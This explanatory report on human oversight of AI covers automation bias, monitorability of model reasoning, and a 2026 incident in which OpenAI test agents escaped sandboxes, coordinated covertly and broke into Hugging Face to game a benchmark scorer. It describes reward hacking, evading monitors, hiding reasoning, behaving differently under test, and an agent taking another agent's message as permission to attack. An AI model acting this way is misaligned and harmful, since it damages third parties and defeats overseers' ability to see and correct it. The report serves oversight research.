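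To decide between the two cases, we'd need to know how many serious faults get past review as output grows, and how long they go undetected. Chan and colleagues propose a record of defects at each level of review, which would help because it includes how severe each defect was and when someone found it. But simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes could be misleading. If a company sends its riskiest changes to human reviewers, those changes may contain more faults than the rest even after a very good review.

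A company could avoid this problem by regularly having experts thoroughly check a random sample of the changes that nobody read. If 10 of 500 sampled changes had serious faults, the company could estimate that about 2% of its unread changes were seriously faulty, and multiply that rate by the number of unread changes it merges to estimate the total. The sample wouldn't need to grow with output. If the estimated total fell while output rose, automation would be making the company's code safer overall. If the total rose, the code would be getting less safe even if each change was more reliable than before. The same test would be harder to apply to research results, because experts often disagree about whether an analysis is faulty and may not find out for years.

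## Whether supervision matters most when people and machines share the work

Experts who check a random sample of work that nobody has read can find faults in it. But people miss faults even in work they read, especially once they trust the machine that produced it. Some people conclude that supervision matters most where people and machines share the work, because those systems depend on a person's judgement. Others think it matters most where a machine works alone.

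### Amplifying the intellect

In 1956, the British cyberneticist William Ross Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right option from many. A machine can help a person select from far more options, so Ashby thought it could amplify intelligence much as an engine amplifies physical strength. Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, took up the idea in 1962. He wanted to improve people, tools and working methods as a single system. One of his examples was an architect who designs a building on a screen while a computer works out the effects of each change. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued for a similar partnership in 1960, but he expected machines to outgrow it eventually.

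*Augmented Intelligence*, a guide from the engineers' professional association IEEE, uses the term for systems in which a person makes the final decision. In medicine, such a system might rank the likely diagnoses or warn that two drugs interact, but the doctor decides what to prescribe. In a bank, it might flag suspicious transactions for an analyst to investigate.

### The argument and its rival

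Hospitals and banks can use tools that make mistakes because a doctor or analyst is supposed to catch the serious ones. They might never have let the tools decide alone. If the doctor or analyst starts approving whatever the tool suggests, the tool is in effect deciding alone, and the reason for allowing it is gone. But a person's name is still on every decision, so managers, patients and regulators still believe that someone checks. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create this illusion by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

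The rival claim is that supervision matters more for autonomous systems. A doctor who uses a diagnostic tool may notice a strange result even if she wasn't assigned to check for one. When a machine works alone, a supervisor may be the only person who could notice one.

An example with invented numbers shows what each side gets right. Suppose a tool misses 8% of cancers, and a doctor who checks carefully catches three-quarters of those, so the hospital misses 2%. If the doctor stops checking, the hospital misses 8%. A hospital that knew its tool worked alone might order a second test for every patient. If that test caught half of the tool's misses, the hospital would miss 4%. But a hospital that wrongly believes a doctor is checking has no reason to pay for the test, so it unknowingly misses 8%.

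The rival claim is therefore right that a supervisor makes the most difference where nothing else would catch the error. The argument about shared work is also right that a check people wrongly trust can be worse than none, because it discourages them from adding others. Neither claim holds for every system of either kind. How much supervision matters depends on what other checks exist, how much harm an error would do, and how far other people have relaxed because they trust the supervisor.

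### The lymph-node study

Supporters of augmented intelligence often cite a study of breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016). IEEE gives the study's error rates as 7.5% for AI alone, 3.5% for people alone and 0.5% for the two together, but most readers would misunderstand what these figures mean.

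Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on images of lymph-node tissue and entered it in a competition with 130 test slides. The organisers scored entries by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer is rated more likely to have cancer than a randomly chosen slide without it. The network scored 0.925, one pathologist scored 0.966, and the two combined scored 0.995. The "error rates" are 1 minus these scores, so they measure how often such a pair of slides would be ranked in the wrong order, not the share of patients who would be misdiagnosed.

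The pathologist and the network evaluated the slides separately, and Wang and colleagues combined their answers afterwards, so the pathologist didn't supervise the network either. Combining the answers worked well because the two tended to make different mistakes.

Suppose a doctor misses 4% of cancers, a machine misses 8%, and their misses are unrelated. If both examine every slide and the hospital follows up anything that either one flags, it misses 4% of 8%, or about 0.3%, though it has more false alarms. If the doctor instead sees the machine's answer first and always accepts it, the hospital misses 8%, twice as many as the doctor would alone. The study is good evidence for getting two independent opinions, but it doesn't show that a person who reviews a machine's answers will catch its mistakes.

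The advantage of combining people and machines didn't last long either. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* reports that by the end of the competition in November 2016, the best algorithm scored 0.994 by itself, while pathologists with limited time scored 0.810.

### When people make the result worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The table gives differences in performance as numbers of standard deviations, so results from different tasks can be compared. A positive number means the combination did better.

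| People and AI together, compared with | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but on average the two together did worse than the stronger one alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

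In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. For every 100 hotel reviews, people must have changed at least four of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones.

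Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference overall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a possible reason, based on a reanalysis of the same 74 papers. In most of the experiments, people didn't find out whether their decisions had been right, so they couldn't learn when to trust the AI. Explanations were associated with better results when people got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. This finding comes from comparing separate studies, so other differences between them could explain it.

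*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons, if the AI is more accurate. One answer is that some errors cost far more than others. Suppose a supervisor wrongly blocks ten good actions, at a cost of $1,000 each, and correctly blocks one that would have cost $1 million. A measure of average accuracy would count this supervision as a failure, even though it saved the company $990,000.

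### What happened to colonoscopy skills

Supervisors also need to stay good enough at the work to notice errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps (growths in the bowel). The doctors averaged about 28 years' experience. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors started using it.

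In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate among 648 patients examined without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

AI may not have caused all of this fall. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. One doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggested that their habits had changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors became worse at finding breast cancer on mammograms when they expected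 AI support.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found none. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they had stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the study found almost no lasting change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*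 (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better later, but it studied only six doctors.

Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That would reassure a doctor whose AI is withdrawn more than a supervisor, who has to notice the AI's errors while using it every day.

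### The ironies of automation

Long before either study, engineers had the same problem in factories and aircraft. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to the operator, who often has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely control the process lose the skill to do so, and they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work needs more skill than usual.

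Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine has no time for this. Operators can't solve the problem by watching the machine constantly, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

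Supervision is hardest when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people. The operator can't check those decisions one by one, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge's paper supports both sides of the argument about when supervision matters most. She thought the human contribution could become more crucial as control systems became more advanced, which fits the rival claim. But the operators she described shared the work with the machine, and this way of sharing it made them worse at supervising.

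### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to follow its plan, check its actions and foresee their consequences while trying to get a job done. After approving many harmless requests, people stop reading them carefully. Experienced programmers take shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will stick to its plan or that code that passes its tests is correct.

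The damage could spread to the agents if developers train them on users' approvals. In the earlier example of an agent fixing a bug, honest work succeeded 60% of the time. If a tired overseer catches only 30% of cheats, cheating succeeds 70% of the time, more often than honest work, so training would reward agents for getting past the overseer.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several remedies that developers and employers could combine:

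- Overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and group related actions so that people can review them together.
- Employers plant known errors in agents' work to test whether overseers catch them.
- Overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- Employers choose overseers who don't benefit from approving the work, and reward them for careful checking.

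Planted errors would let a company measure reviewers' attention. If a reviewer caught 18 of 20 in January but only 11 of 20 in June, the company would have good reason to act. However, Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a machine's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Tests like this are also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to judge people's performance.

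Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They review other people's research and don't test the remedies on people who oversee agents. Some of that research concerns AI use in general, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The Norwegian doctors also suggest that decline isn't inevitable. Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results, while an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise. But people might learn to oversee agents better if they regularly found out which of their approvals had been mistakes.

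### Supervisors or teammates

In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue that control should come from people and AI working as a team, dividing tasks as the situation changes. They examine military and other high-risk uses, where a person usually plans a task, instructs the machine, monitors it and intervenes if it fails. They describe a vicious circle in which operators lose track of what the system is doing and intervene badly, and the organisation responds by automating more.

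Sharing the work with machines would keep people involved throughout, so they would be better prepared when something went wrong. But teammates need to understand each other's abilities and limits and to signal when they are in trouble. Tsamados and colleagues admit that this is especially difficult for modern AI models, which are unpredictable and often can't identify what they can't do.

Teamwork could also weaken independent judgement, which made the lymph-node combination so accurate. A person who has spent all day developing a plan with an agent will struggle to find its flaws. The team also cannot share responsibility equally, because an AI system "cannot bear responsibility", as *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* puts it.

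Gaube and colleagues propose keeping the benefits of both by separating the people who do a task with AI from the people who oversee it. In their example from radiology, one doctor uses AI to read a scan, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the AI's performance. The first doctor can work closely with the AI because someone else is responsible for checking the result. This takes more staff, and the auditor could become complacent too, but the auditor didn't help make the decision being checked.

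### What Article 14 requires

European law relies heavily on this kind of supervision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while the systems are in use. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The oversight is meant to reduce risks that remain after technical safeguards.

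Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and intervene in its operation. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision. A doctor can know about automation bias and still suffer from it. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre, noted that experts might also find it safer to agree with AI than to overrule it and have to defend that decision if it turned out to be wrong.

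Under the act as passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Whether an AI laboratory is a joint system

The act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include the agents that AI companies use to write their own code. But the companies defend using these agents much as a hospital defends using a diagnostic tool. Anthropic says that people supervise the research Claude leads, and OpenAI says that people are still central to AI development.

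In practice, a laboratory is partly a joint system and partly an autonomous one. Researchers choose most of the questions and agents do much of the work. Some of Anthropic's code changes need a person's approval and others don't. The rival claim fits the changes that need no approval, because only automated checks can stop a fault from reaching the company's software. The company at least knows this and can add other safeguards. The argument about shared work fits the changes that a person approves without understanding them, because the record shows a human check that didn't really happen.

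Laboratories may also be relying on skills that people learned before agents did most of the coding. Bainbridge had the same concern about automated plants, where former manual operators were drawing on experience that the next generation wouldn't have. A company could test this by planting faults in code and checking whether reviewers who still regularly program by hand find more of them than those who have stopped. It would need to adjust for differences in experience or assign people to the two groups at random.

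The findings of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that if models become better than researchers at deciding what to do next, researchers who overrule them will often make the work worse. Managers will then be tempted to stop people from interfering. But the AI systems in those experiments made ordinary mistakes, and supervisors in a laboratory also have to guard against misaligned models. A misaligned model could give better answers than its supervisors almost every time and still do serious harm in the few cases where it predicted they would not check. To learn whether supervisors would catch this, a company would have to test them against an agent instructed to hide sabotage in otherwise good work.

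## What supervisors can still see of a model's work

Supervisors can catch an agent that hides sabotage in good work only if it leaves evidence where they can look. The fifth claim in the chain, that better tools don't close the oversight gap, therefore depends partly on how much of a model's work people can see, which researchers call monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

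### Four places to look

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things an overseer can examine: a model's internal activity, its visible reasoning, its actions, and the messages it exchanges with other agents. Suppose several agents are comparing two training methods, and one agent leaves a failed run out of the results, making one method look better than it is.

A log of the agent's actions might show that it opened ten result files and used nine, but not why it left one out. Perhaps the file was unreadable, and the agent was right to omit it. Actions still matter most for preventing harm, because a safeguard that blocks a dangerous command works whatever the model's reasons were.

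The visible reasoning could settle the matter if it included a remark that the failed run would spoil the comparison. It may also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. But a model produces this text much as it produces any other, and the text can omit whatever led to the decision.

Internal activity is the numbers that pass through the network while it works. Researchers can train a small program called a probe to look for patterns in these numbers, such as those that accompanied deception in known cases. A probe doesn't rely on what the model writes. But it finds only the kinds of pattern it has learned, and training the model further may change those patterns.

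Finally, the messages might show that a second agent suggested dropping the run. That would be useful in a laboratory where cheating spreads between agents, as it did in Vaid's experiments, but messages show little about a decision one agent made alone.

Visible reasoning has been especially valuable to supervisors. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one OpenAI model read another's reasoning for signs of reward hacking, and found that this could work far better than checking actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of tests, and found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

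The Decoder reports that in AISI's study of cheating by AI models, reading the models' reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

### Why present methods may not last

For AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the research on these methods and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities. They concluded that present methods largely work on today's systems, but only because those systems happen to reason in text, have a limited ability to game tests, and represent ideas internally in ways that people can partly interpret. Future models may have none of these properties.

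The study identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and concluded that newer techniques were not mature enough to compensate. Developers don't routinely measure many of the properties involved, so they could lose some oversight without noticing.

The experts disagreed about four things in particular. The first was whether developers will switch to latent reasoning designs, in which a model reasons entirely through its internal numbers. Switching would remove one of supervisors' best sources of evidence.

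The experts also disagreed about whether controlling a model's actions would be enough. A developer can block a suspicious action, undo it or make the model try again. If that prevents enough harm, losing the ability to see the model's reasoning matters less. Otherwise, developers need strong evidence before release that the model is aligned. Much of that evidence comes from honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. The experts disagreed about how much honeypots prove, and about whether a model trained to be honest, or to reason more openly, would stay that way in real use.

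Controlling an agent's actions seems less promising for AI research than for many other jobs. A safeguard can recognise a command to delete a database, but an agent that distorts an experiment may only edit a script, which is a routine part of its work.

### More work without written steps

AISI returned to the subject in December with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI explains that this matters now because recent incidents, including one during its own testing, show that AI systems don't always behave as their developers intend.

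AISI measures, among other things, how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best of the earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take the same student about 40 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

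*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an independent test with a wider range of tasks. Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra came close to the maximum score. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

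When a model works something out without writing, it leaves no text for a supervisor to read. Forty minutes of unwritten work might be enough to decide which result to leave out of a report. Models can do far more with written reasoning, and METR found that one Claude model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ, but it suggests that long and complicated schemes would still need visible reasoning. AISI likewise considers monitoring useful for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

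Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at this when asked, and called the result good news because such models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning. By December, AISI had found that recent models could leave out specified content more reliably than older ones, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures on how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

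When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor (*Safety overview*, 2026). In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

A drop in flags is harder to interpret when the monitor may be seeing less of the model's work. Suppose each model misbehaves 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 of the old model's cases but only 40 of the new one's. The new model gets half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra improved, including a new set of alignment tests, so missed cases are probably not the whole explanation for the drop. But the company can no longer treat the number of flags as a simple measure of progress.

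### What drives the decline

Ordinary progress in pre-training seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked at how much models can do without visible reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they write. Both are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

The study found that models can do more without written reasoning when their base model, the model as it is after pre-training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

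perplexity = 1 ÷ (average probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

The average here is a geometric mean. If the model always gave the correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. It makes sense that perplexity is linked to unwritten reasoning, because some training text gives a difficult question followed immediately by its answer, and a model can predict that answer well only if it does the intermediate work internally.

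Developers can't easily avoid this cause, because lower perplexity is one of the main things they want from pre-training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) therefore calls for all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to monitorability in their own models, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then estimate how much a planned improvement in pre-training would reduce monitorability.

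Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. According to draganover, Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its data through some of the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation before it writes each word. This is a step toward the complete switch to latent reasoning that some of AISI's experts feared, though a looped model still writes reasoning that people can read.

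In March, OpenAI reported that a model's control over its reasoning fell quickly with more post-training. It later found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control. This suggests that developers can't count on post-training to keep reasoning honest.

### How penalties can hide reasoning

Developers can also damage visible reasoning by penalising what a model writes in it. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Its developers penalise every mention, and afterwards the model still takes 100 shortcuts but mentions only 40. Anyone who counted only the mentions would think the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

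But a supervisor who relied on the model's reasoning would now miss 60 shortcuts instead of 10. As with reward hacking, the model has improved its score without doing what the developers wanted.

Models may learn to hide misbehaviour in their reasoning even when developers leave the reasoning out of the scoring. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised small models only for what they said in their final answers. When they penalised a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated, the admission disappeared from its reasoning too. These were early results in simplified settings, but every developer trains on final answers, so it is worth finding out whether the effect occurs in large models.

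### When a model suspects a test

Developers rely on tests partly because they can't watch everything a model does after release. But a test predicts later behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Phoenix reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

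Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 evaluation runs, evaluators would probably find misbehaviour in only about one of the other 40 and estimate a rate of roughly 0.1%. If suspicion did not change its behaviour, they would find about 20 cases and estimate the rate correctly.

Evaluators could look separately at the 40 runs in which the model didn't mention suspecting a test, but even if it behaved well in all of them, it might still misbehave as much as 7% of the time. They would also be relying on the model's written reasoning to identify those runs. A model that does more of its work without writing it down may suspect a test without mentioning it, and running more tests wouldn't solve that.

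A model that often suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily pretending to be good. It can consider that it might be in a test and then dismiss the idea, or behave as it would have anyway. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that mentioned alignment tests more often as its capabilities training continued. Its developers first thought it was trying to work out whether a situation was real, but this didn't seem to be its main concern. In a simple test environment, it increasingly followed hints about what would earn a reward, even over direct instructions. If it mentioned tests because it was looking for what would earn a reward, suspicion of tests is partly a by-product of training on scores. That isn't very reassuring, because such a model may behave differently when nobody is scoring it.

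### How developers can preserve visibility

Making tests more realistic is one remedy. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from tools can show a model that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them, which gives it evidence of how they behave in real work. That evidence comes later than a test result, so some harm may already have happened.

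Developers can also measure how visible a model's reasoning is and publish the results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which had contributors from several competing companies, called visible reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote this paper, which also asked developers to report those effects. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor. In April it had also released most of the data from its monitorability tests, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. But OpenAI released Astra anyway, and reporting a decline in monitorability doesn't stop the decline.

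Training might reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of post-training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output:

information = uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it

If a reader thinks two answers are equally likely, reasoning that makes clear which one the model will give removes all of the uncertainty. The method doesn't penalise particular content, so it gives the model less reason to hide anything. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful, including one trained to get past a monitor. But reasoning can let a reader predict an answer perfectly without giving the real reason for it. For example, an agent could write that it will leave out a failed run without mentioning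 that the run would have spoiled its result.

Preserving readable reasoning may sometimes conflict with other safety methods. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This could make models safer, but it may require training on the reasoning. According to the brief, process supervision could be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors.

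OpenAI and AISI both want methods that don't depend on visible reasoning, such as better ways to interpret a model's internal activity. Those methods would have to improve faster than visible reasoning declines. In May, AISI judged that they weren't ready to replace it. A developer that adopts a less readable design before they are ready would lose an imperfect but working method and have to rely on others that may not work.

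## What the incidents of 2026 show about losing control

Visible reasoning helps supervisors only if a person or a program reads it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing wrote openly in their reasoning about breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had programs that could have flagged this, but it wasn't running them on that test and found out a week after the break-in ended. Later that month, agents that AISI was testing also targeted real people and organisations.

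### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems that test how good a model is at hacking. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them away from the internet and one another.

Other agents had already got around such restrictions during training. On May 12, one left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. More agents found the note and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By May 26, some were also reaching the internet without permission.

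Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs of trouble. OpenAI's own account includes three before the attack:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
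| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| July 5 | An outage, and signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7 |

Chin and colleagues' loop of sensing, deciding and intervening helps locate the failures. On June 27, staff had the main facts and could have stopped the test, but decided not to. In July they intervened, but they treated the problem as a security hole and closed it without addressing the agents' habit of working together. The agents' speed doesn't explain these failures, because people had weeks to act.

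### Five days in July

On July 8, agents in the new tests started communicating again. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the main message board by July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents began giving others assignments, and one sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

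About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of its systems to having administrator-level access to several. They also copied private data and source code. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, about five a minute.

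OpenAI didn't know about the attack, so it didn't end it on purpose. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an unidentified outside process shut them down. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls this a "stunning turn of events", since OpenAI soon learned that its own agents were responsible.

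OpenAI discovered the agents' link to the Hugging Face breach because they had turned to its internal systems and set off an alert there at 12:03 UTC on July 19. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, agents gained administrator access to an internal research cluster. OpenAI identified the link on July 20 and made it public the next day.

### Whether better monitoring would have stopped it

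OpenAI has since connected programs that monitor agents' reasoning to a system that alerts staff. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On July 19, even if staff had taken the full hour, following this rule would have ended the tests about three hours before the agents took over the cluster. The rule might also have helped on June 27, but only if someone had classed that alert as severe.

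OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents were very explicit in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so they may do less well on new kinds of behaviour. The monitors also depend on models continuing to write down their reasoning.

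### What the agents were trying to do

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any problem in the test. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected the scorer to check how they got each answer as well. Early reports had said that they wanted to steal the answers.

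OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the attack was aimed at, so the agents gained nothing from this elaborate reward hacking. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents had a strong reason to cheat on the test. As calculated earlier, cheating on an impossible problem is worthwhile if there is any chance of getting away with it. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

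ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its problems can't be solved in the intended way. Models failed to solve only 22% of the problems, so if the estimate is right, they must have passed some by unintended means.

Impossible problems explain only part of the agents' behavior. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training that rewarded models for working together. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and its training had made it unusually persistent. Cooperation and persistence are both useful in an agent that does research.

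Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Some refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking an outside company, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the other agent's message as permission, although no person had given any.

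### How outsiders investigated

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine researchers there and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

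The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, or very roughly 750,000 words, they would total almost a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would need more than 30 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, which may have made those agents' conduct look better than it was.

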